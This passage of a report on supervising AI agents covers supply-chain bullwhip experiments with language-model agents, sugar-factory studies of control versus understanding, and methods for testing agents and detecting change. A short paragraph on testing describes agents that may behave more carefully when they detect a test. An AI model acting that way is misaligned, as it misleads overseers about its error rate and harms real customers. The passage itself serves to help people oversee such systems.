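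Another 11 student teams saw a chart of all four players' stocks. Their orders varied less, mainly at the distributor and the factory, where players could see shortages coming. But 42 of these 44 players still neglected goods they had ordered but not yet received. The chart showed what each player had in stock or owed, but not the total on order, so the experiment did not test whether displaying that total would help.

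The benefit of the chart is also uncertain. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, repeated the comparison with 484 students at two universities. At both, the typical player's orders varied less with the chart, but the difference was statistically significant at only one (p = 0.048, against p = 0.221 at the other). A few players' orders varied so widely that, in one group, the mean variance of a player's orders was 8,434 while the median was about 20.

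### Language models in all four roles

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each role to a language-model agent. Every week the agent read its stock, the cases it owed, the latest incoming order and its own last order and delivery, then replied with the number of cases to order. Customer demand rose from four to eight cases a week, as in the classic game. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all.

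In 20-week games with no special help, agents using the small model Qwen-3 4B cost 77% less than the average student team, and agents using GPT-5 mini cost 33% less. The older GPT-4o mini cost more than twice as much as the students. The best set-up, Qwen with a spending limit and access to customer demand, cost about 80% less. (One table in the appendix attributes the Qwen results to a different model, Qwen2.5 3B.)

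The student average of $3,207 is well above what a typical team spent. The median was $1,735, and seven of the 11 teams spent less than GPT-5 mini's average of $2,142. Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth team, which spent $208,920. Including it would have raised the student average to about $20,350. Qwen's advantage is more convincing, because only one student team spent less than Qwen's average of $728.

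The researchers also ran each set of agents through the same 25-week game 30 times. The last two rows of the table show the effect of remedies discussed below.

| Agents | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Costliest of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
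| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Demand, instructions and starting stocks were identical in every run, so the differences came from the agents. A firm that chose GPT-5 mini because of its average cost could end up paying more than twice that amount.

### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences between runs "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a player's orders vary from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much the order for a particular week varies when the same game is repeated. The ratio between neighbouring links is:

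Ψ = (variance of an agent's order across runs) / (variance of its customer's order across runs)

Both variances are for the same week. Agent bullwhip occurs when their ratio, Ψ, is above 1. Suppose that in week 15 of four runs, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases and the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12. Both agents' orders average 8 cases, but the variances are 0.5 and 8, so Ψ is 16. Agent bullwhip can also develop over time, when the same agent's orders differ more between runs in later weeks than in earlier ones.

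Qwen's agents showed both patterns. The retailer's orders barely differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's differed a great deal, and the differences grew over the weeks. The differences also appeared in a test where customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand could not explain them.

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order. Runs still differed substantially and still included extreme orders, and using the median answer instead gave similar results.

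Their explanation is that the model has no sound ordering policy. It overreacts to cases owed or forgets goods on order, and asking again produces the same faulty reasoning. They also show that even small random variation can grow along a chain. In a simplified model where each agent's decision includes independent variation with variance σ², the variance of orders across runs at link k is at least:

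2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2mλ + 2m²λ²/(2 − λ)

Here m is the number of weeks of demand that an agent tries to cover, and λ is the weight it gives to the latest order in its forecast. With m = 5 and λ = 0.1, Γ is about 2.3, and the factory's variance is at least about 20 times the retailer's.

This model explains why some variation would survive voting, but not why voting reduced it so little. If voting had halved σ², the variance would have halved at every link. Perhaps the model placing the orders was often almost equally likely to give two very different answers, such as 8 and 16. Even 100 votes can then go either way, and after that the runs are in different situations.

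### Limits, information and training

A spending limit reduced costs without changing the model. Each agent received a fixed budget and could not order more than it could pay for. In the 20-week games, this cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen. The limit helped Qwen much more in the longer games than in the 20-week ones, cutting its average cost by 22% and the cost of its most expensive run by 45%.

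The limit works because most of the expensive mistakes are orders that are far too large. Long and colleagues knew total customer demand in advance, and in the longer games they set the limit at twice that amount. A firm has to estimate demand, and a limit based on a low estimate would cause shortages when customers need more.

Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Qwen. Giving the agents five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the newer models did worse with this than with the latest figure alone.

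Further training reduced Qwen's costs the most. The model played groups of games with random demand, and the training reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than the same role's decisions in the same week of other games. The trained agents then played the classic game, whose demand pattern they had not practised on. Their average cost fell by 40%, and no order reached 100 cases.

Training a separate model for each role, using only that role's costs, gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues conclude that training needs cost information from the whole chain. But in their main results, the successful training also scored each decision by the costs of the role that made it. The clear difference was that one shared model learned from all four roles, which may have mattered more than the cost information.

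Even the trained agents played far from optimally. They incurred costs of $952 over 25 weeks, more than four times the $204 incurred over about 36 weeks using Sterman's rule with ideal settings. The comparison is rough, because the two versions of the game may differ in detail and Sterman chose the settings for this demand pattern. Still, a firm that needs only a sensible order quantity may do better with a formula than with a language model.

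### Agents that repeat the human error

Stronger models also neglect goods on order. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran Croson and Donohue's version of the game with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models, for 32 games per combination of agents. Order swings grew along the chain in every combination, and the agents consistently gave less weight to goods on order than to stock. A simple formula that subtracted incoming shipments showed neither effect to a statistically significant degree.

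Jiang and colleagues also replaced one agent in a chain of weaker models with a stronger model. When the stronger agent was the wholesaler, distributor or factory, its own costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose, and orders varied more. The researchers think the stronger agent reacted more skilfully to misleading local information. A firm that upgrades one agent should therefore check the results for the whole chain.

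When agents could see every link's stock, orders varied less in all four teams that used a single model. Long and colleagues found that similar information helped little and often made orders vary more. The two studies used different models and demand patterns, so a firm can't assume that extra information will help its agents.

Results from older models are less consistent. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found that only two of 11 reproduced the benefit of sharing stock information, but it required p < 0.01, which the human experiments did not reach either. It also found that agents near the factory could destabilise the chain even when those near the customer used the shared information well.

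Agents' instructions also affect the size of the swings. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, gave agents different attitudes to risk. The swings were largest when agents prioritized avoiding shortages and smallest when they balanced the costs of shortages and surplus. An overseer who responds to one shortage by telling every agent to prioritize avoiding shortages could make the next swing worse.

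### What the overseer sees

No person supervised the agents in these experiments, so the results show what can go wrong in a chain but not whether a supervisor would notice. Two features of the results suggest that noticing would be hard.

An overseer sees only one run of the real process. A good quarter doesn't show how else the same agents might have behaved with the same customers, so the firm has to replay past demand many times in a test system to find out. If one run in 30 goes badly wrong, a firm that tries five runs has an 84% chance of seeing no failure, and even 30 runs leave a 36% chance. The firm should look at the costliest runs as well as the average, and decide whether it could afford one.

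The damage may also appear far from its source. Suppose the complaints firm replaces faulty kettles through a chain of agents that stock a local depot, a national warehouse and an importer. In March a bad batch doubles the number of replacements. The depot's agent reorders the same missing kettles every week while the first order is still on its way. The agents above it respond to the inflated orders, and by June the importer has far too many kettles. Customers have received their replacements, and the overseer's morning screen looks normal.

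An overseer would learn more by comparing the orders each agent received with the orders it placed, starting at the customer's end, than by starting where the kettles are piling up. The first agent whose orders swing much more than its customer's is the one to examine. An overseer who starts at the pile-up will probably blame the importer's agent, or unpredictable customers, as Sterman's players did. Large orders alone are weak evidence against an agent, since the Suds factory received orders for 50 cases and made the swings smaller. The screen should also show how many kettles each agent has on order, because both people and language models tend not to account for them.

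### Chains that do other work

The bullwhip effect depends on three conditions: each link tries to keep some quantity at a target, its corrections take time to work, and its requests become the next link's demand. Chains that don't handle goods can also meet these conditions. Sterman mentions a similar game about an insurance company's claims department, in which managers seemed to do badly for the same reasons. Croson and Donohue cite another about processing mortgages, in which sharing information about customer demand reduced the swings in capacity.

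AI agents could meet the conditions when they request staff, computing power or work from other agents. For example, an agent that hears nothing for an hour may send its request again, and the receiving agent may start extra helpers to handle what looks like a rush. Neither agent has allowed for work already under way. The equivalent of a spending limit would be a cap on how many open requests or active helpers each agent can have at once.

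The analogy is much weaker for a chain in which one agent sorts complaints, another decides refunds and a third writes the letters. A sorting mistake can still affect the letters, and repeated runs can give different results. But no agent is trying to refill a stock, so there is no reason to expect the mistake to grow at each step. Unlike players in the game, agents in a real ordering chain can also ask each other why an order has doubled and may be able to cancel it, which could help.

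## Controlling a system without understanding it, and testing it to learn how it works

An overseer might keep a chain of AI agents that place orders steady for a year and still not know what they would do if demand doubled. Psychologists have studied this gap between control and understanding since the 1970s, often with Donald Broadbent's small simulated sugar factory.

### Running the sugar factory

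Participants manage a factory that should produce 9,000 tons of sugar every round. Their only decision is how many workers to hire, from 100 to 1,200 in steps of 100. One equation, which they never see, sets the output:

P(t) = 2 × W(t) − P(t−1) + noise

P is the output in thousands of tons and W is the workforce in hundreds. The noise is −1, 0 or +1, with equal probability. Output can't fall below 1,000 tons or rise above 12,000. Because of the noise, experimenters count anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target.

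The minus sign causes most of the difficulty, because high output in one round lowers output in the next. The table follows two invented managers for four rounds, leaving out the noise. Both start with 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons.

| Round | First manager's workers | Output in tons | Second manager's workers | Output in tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 10,000 | 800 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 700 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
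| 3 | 900 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 800 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The first manager follows a seemingly sensible rule, hiring more workers when output is too low and fewer when it is too high, but 800 workers produce 10,000 tons in round 1 and only 4,000 in round 4. The second manager knows the best rule, which is to choose the workforce halfway between the current output and the target. In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey derive this rule from the equation. When output is 6,000 tons, the halfway point to the 9,000-ton target is 7,500 tons, or 750 workers, rounded up to 800. When output is 10,000 tons, the rule gives 950 workers, rounded up to 1,000. Even with the noise, this rule would keep the factory on target in about five rounds out of six.

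Most people do much worse. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, had 38 people at the University of Bonn run the factory for two blocks of 30 rounds. On average, they were on target in 7.6 rounds of the first block and about nine of the second. The researchers also simulated 5,000 managers who hired 900 workers in every round, and these averaged 10.3 rounds on target, slightly more than the people did.

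The simulated managers got middling scores while ignoring the factory completely, so a middling score isn't evidence of understanding. Similarly, an overseer at the complaints desk could have a respectable record without ever changing the $100 refund limit, if that limit gives acceptable results in most weeks.

### Better control without better answers

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) compared how well people controlled small systems of this kind with how well they answered written questions about them afterwards. In a typical question, people were given the factory's current output and next workforce and had to predict what it would produce. Practice improved people's control but not their answers. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, much like the training for Lohhausen's mayors.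 Instruction did improve control when people also talked through the task while doing it, but talking without instruction had no effect.

People who controlled the systems better also tended to give worse answers to questions about them. The average correlation across ten sets of results was −0.31, though only one of the ten was significantly negative. Berry and Broadbent's work encouraged the idea that people learn in two ways, deliberately and unconsciously, and can report only what they learn deliberately.

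Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. With 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, a complete table of the factory has 144 entries, even without the noise. Someone who keeps output near 9,000 tons sees the same few entries repeatedly, while someone who controls it badly sees more of the table, and therefore more of the situations the questions cover.

Their results partly support this. In the second block, people who encountered more different situations were on target less often (r = −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (r = 0.37). The first block did not show the whole pattern. Overall, good control and good answers were almost unrelated (r = −0.10), because some people did well at both and others did badly at both. Among the 28 people a statistical model placed between these two groups, the correlation was −0.73. That figure is inflated, because the model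 used the same two scores to form the groups.

People who see more of a system don't always learn more about it. In a second experiment with 81 people, those who had to reach a new target in each of three blocks encountered about 40 different situations, compared with 31 for those whose target stayed the same. But they answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 of 24 compared with 9.7. Buchner and colleagues think the people with changing targets saw too many situations too few times to remember them.

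### Remembering cases

People who don't learn the equation may instead remember what worked. Someone who once hired 1,000 workers at 11,000 tons and hit the target can hire 1,000 again the next time output is 11,000 tons. Dienes and Fahey compare this to a look-up table. In an earlier experiment, they found that people who had practised running the factory did no better than chance in situations they had not met before.

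In their later experiment, 20 people practised for 80 rounds and then said how many workers they would hire at each of the 12 levels of output. They chose correctly for 26% of the levels they had seen during practice and 7% of the new ones. They were no more likely to choose correctly at a level they recognised than at one they had forgotten seeing. They therefore seem to have relied on their memory of cases without being aware of it.

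*Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based* (Taatgen and Wallach, 2002) describes a computer model that stores each round and makes decisions by retrieving the most similar one. The model never learns the equation, but it controlled the factory about as well as 40 students did and showed a similar gap between familiar and new questions. Remembering cases is therefore enough to explain what people achieve, though this doesn't prove that they work the same way.

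Half of these students first watched a recording of another student's 40 rounds instead of running the factory. When they took over, they were on target in 9.5 of 40 rounds, compared with 10.2 for the students who had run it before. The difference was not significant, though 20 students per group are too few to rule out a moderate one. In Funke and Müller's experiment with the creature system, people who had only watched did worse. Watching may prepare people better when the task depends on remembering cases than when it depends on working out what to do.

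An overseer who keeps an AI process's figures on target may therefore still be unable to predict what the agents would do in a new situation. Suppose the complaints overseer has learned to raise the refund limit after Christmas and lower it in March, and ratings stay level for two years. Then a manufacturer recalls a toaster, and complaints triple in a week, most of them about safety. The overseer can't tell from past results whether a higher limit would help or would encourage the agents to refund customers without warning them to stop using the toaster.

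The firm could find out by having the overseer write down, before each change, what should happen to refunds, repeat complaints and ratings. It would then compare these predictions with the results, separately for familiar and unfamiliar situations. An overseer who relies on remembered cases should predict well in familiar situations and much worse in unfamiliar ones. A written exam would be a poor substitute, since Berry and Broadbent's participants got better at answering questions without getting better at control.

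Dienes and Fahey describe an experiment by Stanley and colleagues in which people stopped after every ten rounds of a similar task to write instructions for someone else. The writers got better at the task well before their instructions improved. The instructions helped the people who followed them only if they were written at least 40 rounds after the writer had improved. A new overseer may therefore learn little from the notes of a predecessor who has only recently learned to do the job well.

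The sugar factory probably exaggerates the gap, because its equation is so hard to guess. Taatgen and Wallach argue that people rely on cases when they can't find the rule and learn rules when they can. The complaints overseer can see without an experiment that a higher refund limit increases spending. The gap is likely to be wider where an effect depends on what happened earlier, as it does in the factory.

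### Three ways to test a system

People can also learn how a system works by experimenting with it. Take an invented system with three inputs, A, B and C, and two outputs, Y and Z:

Y(next) = Y + 2 × A − B

Z(next) = Z + B + 3 × C − 2

The tester can set each input to any whole number from zero upwards but can't see the equations. The −2 means Z falls by two every round on its own. The table shows what the tester would see.

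| Test | A | B | C | Change in Y | Change in Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Vary only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Vary only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Vary only C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Change everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +2 |

Varying one input at a time, with the others at zero, shows which input caused a change. For example, it can show that only A raises Y and that B lowers it.

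Leaving every input at zero shows how the system drifts on its own. Here Z falls by two without any input. It also falls by two when A is on, so A has no effect. It falls by only one when B is on, so B raises it by one, and it rises by one when C is on, so C raises it by three. Without the zero-input round, the tester would conclude that A and B lower Z and that C raises it by only one.

Changing all the inputs at once is quick, but the results are hard to interpret, because Y's rise of one could come from any mixture of the three inputs. Effects can also cancel out. If the tester sets A to 1, B to 2 and C to 0, neither output moves, and A and B seem to have no effect. In principle, four well-chosen combinations are enough to work out every effect, because each output has only four unknowns (the three effects and the drift). But the tester would have to solve four equations for each output,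 which few people can do in their heads under time pressure.

The sugar factory has only one input, so the useful experiment is to hold it constant. A manager who hires 800 workers every round, starting from 6,000 tons, gets 10,000, 6,000, 10,000 and 6,000 tons over the next four rounds, apart from noise. Since output swings while the workforce stays the same, it must depend on earlier output. But this manager misses the target every other round, so anyone trying to score well has a reason to avoid this experiment.

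### Specific goals and open goals

People with a target tend to adjust toward it. According to Taatgen and Wallach, Dienes and Fahey found that a few simple rules accounted for 86% of the first ten decisions people made in the factory. The main rule was to raise the workforce by up to 200 when output was too low and lower it by up to 200 when output was too high.

Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak (1996) used a simulated biology laboratory to study how strategy and goals affect learning. *The Efficacy and Development of Students' Problem-Solving Strategies During Compulsory Schooling* (Molnár and Csapó, 2018) summarises the results. In the first experiment, 36 undergraduates explored the system over several rounds and increasingly varied one thing at a time. The more they did so, the better they tended to perform, but they generally did not solve the problem completely. Strategy effectiveness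 correlated negatively with error (−0.32 and −0.54).

A second experiment showed that the goal affects which strategy people use. People with a specific goal try to reach a set of values, while people with an open goal try to find out how the system works. In *When the goal gets in the way*, Pretz and Zimmerman describe the general finding that open goals, unlike specific ones, encourage people to test hypotheses, which helps them discover rules.

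In their own three experiments, people predicted which way a balance scale would tip, given weights at various distances from the middle. Some of those with an open goal worked out the rule. But among people who never found it, those with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on the difficult problems. Someone who explores without finding the rule may therefore do worse than someone who just tried to get the answers right.

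An overseer who must keep daily refunds below $8,000 has a specific goal every working day. If the firm wants the overseer to understand the agents, it has to set aside time when the refund target doesn't apply and provide a test copy of the system where a bad result does no harm. It should also check after a while whether the overseer is learning anything.

### Results from thousands of students

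Researchers have used MicroDYN, a set of very small simulated systems, to study exploration on a large scale. Molnár and Csapó gave it to 4,371 Hungarian students aged 9 to 18. In one problem, two brands of cat food affect how active a cat is and how much it purrs. Students had three minutes to try different amounts of each food and draw arrows showing what affected what. They then saw the correct diagram and had 90 seconds and at most four attempts to bring the cat's activity and purring to given levels.

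The computer recorded every setting the students tried. Molnár and Csapó first checked whether a student's trials contained enough information to work out the whole system, and then whether the student had solved the problem. Many trials added no new information, because the student repeated a setting or changed an input whose effect was already known. Even students who had collected all the information they needed did not always succeed, because they still had to notice what the results meant.

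Students who varied one input at a time in an orderly sequence did best. Those who ran the same tests but scattered them among other trials came next, and those who used other methods did worst. Molnár and Csapó call the orderly students "conscious" users of the strategy, but they inferred this from the order of the trials and didn't ask the students what they were doing. An orderly sequence might also help because it is easier to remember.

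Other large studies have found similar results. *Taking a Closer Look* cites an analysis of a task from PISA 2012, the international school assessment, in which varying one thing at a time helped explain differences in performance. Among 1,476 Finnish ninth-graders who worked on MicroDYN problems, those who occasionally watched the system without interfering did better, while those who intervened very often did worse. Both patterns remained after the researchers accounted for one-at-a-time testing.

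These results can't show how much the strategy itself helps, because abler students may both explore better and solve more problems. The choice of problems also favours the strategy. Molnár and Csapó analysed only six, which they selected because varying one input at a time was the best way to explore them, and none had drift or delays. *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving* adds that MicroDYN's systems are small enough for people to understand completely in about five minutes, which nobody can do with an AI agent.

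Molnár and Csapó describe a study by Beckmann and Goode in which 80 psychology students explored a simulated system. When the variables had familiar names, students assumed they knew how they were connected and were less likely to test their assumptions. The complaints overseer also works entirely with familiar names. A setting called "refund limit" sounds as if it affects only refunds, so the overseer may never check whether it also changes how often the agents ask for photographs of the damage.

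### Testing AI agents

The same methods apply to AI agents. An overseer can change one sentence of the instructions, remove one tool or grant one permission, and see what happens. But an AI agent can give two different answers to the same complaint, whereas the inputs of a MicroDYN problem have the same effect every time.

Suppose the agents refund a certain type of complaint 60% of the time, and a new instruction would raise this to 70%. The overseer tests one complaint without the instruction and one with it. There is a 54% chance that both get the same result, so the instruction seems to do nothing, and an 18% chance that only the complaint without it is refunded, so the instruction seems to reduce refunds. The overseer sees the true direction of the effect only 28% of the time.

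Repeated runs solve this, but the firm may need many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 280 runs of each version. Detecting a rise from 60% to 90% would take only about 25 of each. Running one complaint 280 times would answer the question only for that complaint, so the firm should use many complaints and give both versions the same ones. The supply-chain agents' costs varied widely between identical runs, which shows why repeated runs are needed.

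Running the system unchanged is as useful here as in a small one. If the firm runs two identical versions side by side, any difference between their results is due to chance, and a new instruction has to produce a larger difference to be worth discussing. If the unchanged version's results today differ from last month's by more than chance would explain, something other than the instruction has changed, such as the underlying model.

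Adding a single sentence to the agents' instructions may also change several things at once. "Keep replies short" may shorten the letters, make them sound colder and discourage the agents from asking questions. The overseer could compare it with another sentence of the same length and purpose, such as "Use no more than 100 words". If ratings fall with only one of them, the cause is probably the wording and not the shorter letters.

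Even careful tests can mislead when two settings interact. In this invented example, the firm considers letting the agents search the order records and telling them to verify every claim.

| Agents can search order records | Agents must verify every claim | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2% |
| Yes | No | 2% |
| No | Yes | 3% |
| Yes | Yes | 11% |

Varying one setting at a time would give the first three rows, and the overseer would expect about 3% with both changes. The real figure is 11%, because the records leave out appliances customers received as gifts, and agents that must verify every claim and can search the records refuse anyone whose name isn't there. Only a test of both changes together would reveal this. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations. The firm can instead test the pairs most likely to affect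 each other, and always test the exact combination it plans to use.

Context can carry over from one test to the next. Suppose the agents keep notes on each customer. In the first test, a dummy customer threatens to post a bad review, and the agent records that this person is difficult. In the second test, the overseer uses the same customer with a new instruction and gets a larger refund. The note, rather than the instruction, may have caused the increase. Starting every run from the same saved state prevents this. But it also hides problems that appear only after long use, such as the loss of accuracy that Şenol found in long conversations, so the firm needs some long tests as well.

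A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Dummy complaints tend to be short, tidy and free of spelling mistakes, and they may all come from the same address. If the agents handle such cases more carefully than real ones, the tests will understate their error rate, and running more tests will not correct the bias. The firm can check for this by comparing the error rate in its tests with the rate among real cases that staff have rechecked. If the agents wrongly refuse 2% of dummy customers and 6% of comparable real ones, the tests are not a good guide to how the agents treat real customers.

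Replaying old complaints with the names changed makes tests more realistic, but only for the agent's first reply. After that, the customer's recorded replies respond to a letter that the new version never wrote. For longer exchanges, the firm can try a change on a small random share of live complaints. This is the most realistic test, but any mistakes affect real customers, so it suits a change of wording better than a new permission to issue payments.

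## Systems whose behaviour changes while they are supervised

Tests show the complaints overseer how the agents behave on the day of the test, but the agents may behave differently a month later. Researchers call a system nonstationary if its rules or parameters change while someone is controlling it. The complaints process is nonstationary, unlike most microworlds.

### Disturbances, new rules and systems that adapt

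Suppose the average customer rating falls from 4.2 to 3.8 in a week. The cause could be a disturbance, such as a snowstorm that delayed deliveries. In that case, the agents are working as before, ratings will recover on their own, and the overseer should leave the settings alone.

The rules could also have changed permanently. For example, an updated model might require a receipt for every refund. Ratings would then stay low until someone acted, and the overseer's experience with the refund limit would be partly out of date, because raising the limit would not help customers without receipts.

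The system may instead be adapting to the overseer. Suppose the overseer overturns the agents' refusal to pay whenever a customer threatens to post a bad review. The agents keep notes on these corrections and start paying anyone who makes a threat. Customers tell each other, threats multiply, and the overseer overturns even more refusals. The corrections are helping to cause the threats, so more corrections make the problem worse.

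The firm can't tell these cases apart from one week of ratings. If it waits, it will learn whether the change was a temporary disturbance, but it will have responded late if the change is permanent. To find out whether the agents' notes are responsible, the firm could send a random share of complaints to agents whose notes it froze before the corrections began. This would not show how customers have adapted, because both sets of agents would receive the same kinds of letters.

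### Seconds at the controls, months at the desk

People who steer a system by hand can adapt quickly when its behaviour changes. *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (van Ham, Pool and Mulder, 2022) describes research from the 1960s that divides this process into three phases. The person detects that the system is responding differently, identifies its new dynamics, and adjusts their control to suit. People generally complete all three phases within two to five seconds.

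Van Ham and colleagues measured how long people take to notice a change in the system they are controlling. Six students with experience of similar tasks used a side stick to keep a simulated aircraft's pitch on a moving target. At first, the stick's position roughly set how fast the pitch changed. Partway through each run, it began to set the acceleration instead, so stopping a movement meant pushing the stick the other way. The students pressed a button when they noticed the change.

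Over 96 runs, the median detection delay was 6.6 seconds, including the time to press the button. The students pressed too early three times and missed one change. Detection seems to take longer here than the whole process did in the older research, possibly because the students started steering differently before they felt sure enough to press.

The students seem to have reacted to outliers. They pressed the button after tracking errors, or rates of change in the error, that were two to six standard deviations from normal. A threshold of 3.9 standard deviations predicted the presses best, although it gave a premature detection in 9% of runs and no detection in 12%.

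This method works because the person sees the error continuously and can learn from each movement of the stick how the system responds. The complaints overseer has neither advantage. If staff recheck 50 cases a week and normally find five errors, a result 3.9 standard deviations above normal requires at least 14 errors. If the error rate rose from 10% to 16%, a week like that would occur only about once in 45 weeks, so a chart that adds up small excesses from week to week works better.

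Identifying the new rules takes even longer. If the overseer needed ten rounds of action and result, and each result took four weeks to appear, the process would take 40 weeks. The developer might replace the model several times in that time. The students also knew a change might come and had practised with it, whereas an overseer may not expect one.

### Reacting too much and too little

When feedback is slow and noisy, the overseer has to judge whether a few bad results mean that something has changed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this judgment using a computer that drew balls from a mostly red urn and could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the mix of colours in each urn and the chance of a switch before each draw.

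Some pairs of urns gave noisy signals, with 60% red balls in one and 40% in the other. The most precise pair had 90% and 10%. The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%.

In the first experiment, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch after each of ten balls, over 18 rounds. When signals were precise and change was frequent, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points but raised them by only 12. When signals were noisy and change was rare, it should have raised them by six points but raised them by only two. People reacted too little in both cases, but the shortfall in percentage points was much larger in the first.

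Random mistakes could produce some of this pattern, so Massey and Wu gave 32 other people sequences for which the right final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. This group's estimates still tended to be too high when signals were noisy and change was rare, and too low when signals were precise and change was frequent.

In the third experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions 42% more often than a perfect reasoner would have. The right time to start predicting blue was when the probability of a switch passed 50%. On average, people first predicted blue when that probability was 11% in the noisiest and most stable system, and 90% in the most precise and changeable one.

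Those two averages somewhat exaggerate the error. In the most changeable system, a single blue ball at the start raises the probability that the blue urn will supply the next ball from 20% to about 75%, so even a perfect reasoner would score well above 50%. In the noisiest system, the probability seldom reaches 50% within ten draws, so almost anyone who predicts blue does so too early.

Massey and Wu call the underlying error "system neglect". People respond mainly to the signal they see and give too little weight to how reliable it is and how often the system changes.

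### What one bad day should mean

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agents' behaviour has already changed for the worse. Staff recheck some cases every day, and a day is "bad" if they find more than a set number of errors. Bad days happen 25% of the time when the agents are working normally and 75% of the time after a change. There is a 5% chance of a change before each new day. Today is a bad day.

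The update takes two steps:

1. Allow for a change since yesterday. The probability becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, or odds of 0.145 / 0.855 = 0.17.
2. Multiply the odds by how much likelier a bad day is after a change, which is 75 / 25 = 3. The new odds are 0.51, which is a probability of 0.51 / 1.51, or about 34%.

In general, with p as the old probability, q as the chance of a change and L as the ratio in the second step:

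new odds = L × (p + (1 − p) × q) / ((1 − p) × (1 − q))

The table shows what the same bad day should mean in three different systems, starting from 10% each time.

| Chance of a bad day before and after a change | Chance of a change each day | Probability of a change after one bad day |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 2% | 17% |
| 25% and 75% | 5% | 34% |
| 10% and 90% | 20% | 78% |

An overseer who feels about 40% sure after any bad day that the system has changed would be far too worried about the first system and far too relaxed about the third. Massey and Wu's participants made roughly this mistake, though they adjusted their judgements a little to suit each system.

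They also had the exact probabilities, whereas an overseer must estimate them, and the firm's own history can help. If three of the developer's 12 model updates last year visibly changed the agents' work, the chance of such a change is about 6% a week.

Practice improves people's ability to detect change only a little. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave 240 students 20 rounds each with a single pair of urns and a fixed chance of switching. After every round, the students found out when the switch had happened. They still earned about 15% less than a perfect reasoner would have, and their pattern of over- and under-reaction had weakened only modestly by the end. Most of the improvement came from students who had precise signals.

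The complaints overseer may never learn whether or when the agents changed. Li and colleagues suggest that waiting before reacting could reduce false alarms. Waiting would suit a firm with noisy ratings and an agent that rarely changes, but it would work poorly for a firm with reliable daily checks and a new model every month.

### Practised strategies that stop working

An overseer who knows that conditions have changed may still carry on as before. Psychologists have studied this with FireChief, a microworld in which people fight a spreading fire with two trucks and two helicopters. In *Cognitive Modeling of Strategies in Dynamic Tasks*, De Obeso Orendain and Wood describe a group who practised on the same fire 16 times, with the same strong wind. They came to favour clearing a line of land to stop the fire spreading, which they did in 65% of their practice games. The average score with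 this strategy was 82, compared with 58 when people followed the fire with water.

These data come from an experiment by José Cañas and colleagues, reported in *Cognitive inflexibility and the development and use of strategies* (2005). They found that people sometimes failed to adapt their strategies to unexpected changes, and that their flexibility depended on the type of training. Inflexibility hurt performance only when the change mattered to the strategy in use. A change in the wind, for example, could leave a firebreak in the wrong place but might make little difference to someone who puts out each fire where it starts.

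Rewards may explain why practice makes people rigid. *An account of cognitive flexibility and inflexibility for a complex dynamic task* describes a computer model that chooses strategies according to past rewards and becomes more or less flexible depending on its training. As a simplified example, suppose people choose the strategy with the best average score so far. Their favourite has been scoring 82 but suddenly drops to 50, while an alternative would score 70. It takes three bad results to pull the favourite's average below 70 after four practice games, and ten after 16 practice games.

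Repetition has a similar effect in a much simpler task. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* reports that people who had taken Chinese characters apart in a familiar way five to eight times were worse at finding an unfamiliar way than people who had used the familiar way once.

In the experiments in *Perseveration on cognitive strategies*, though, most people switched readily between two strategies that worked about equally well, which suggests that people who stick with one often have a good reason. Before calling the overseer inflexible, the firm should check whether another approach would do better.

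It would help to write down why each routine works. If the instruction "Raise the refund limit after Christmas" includes the reason, "because the agents refuse too many gift returns", the overseer can see that it needs reconsidering once a new model handles gift returns properly.

### How AI agents change

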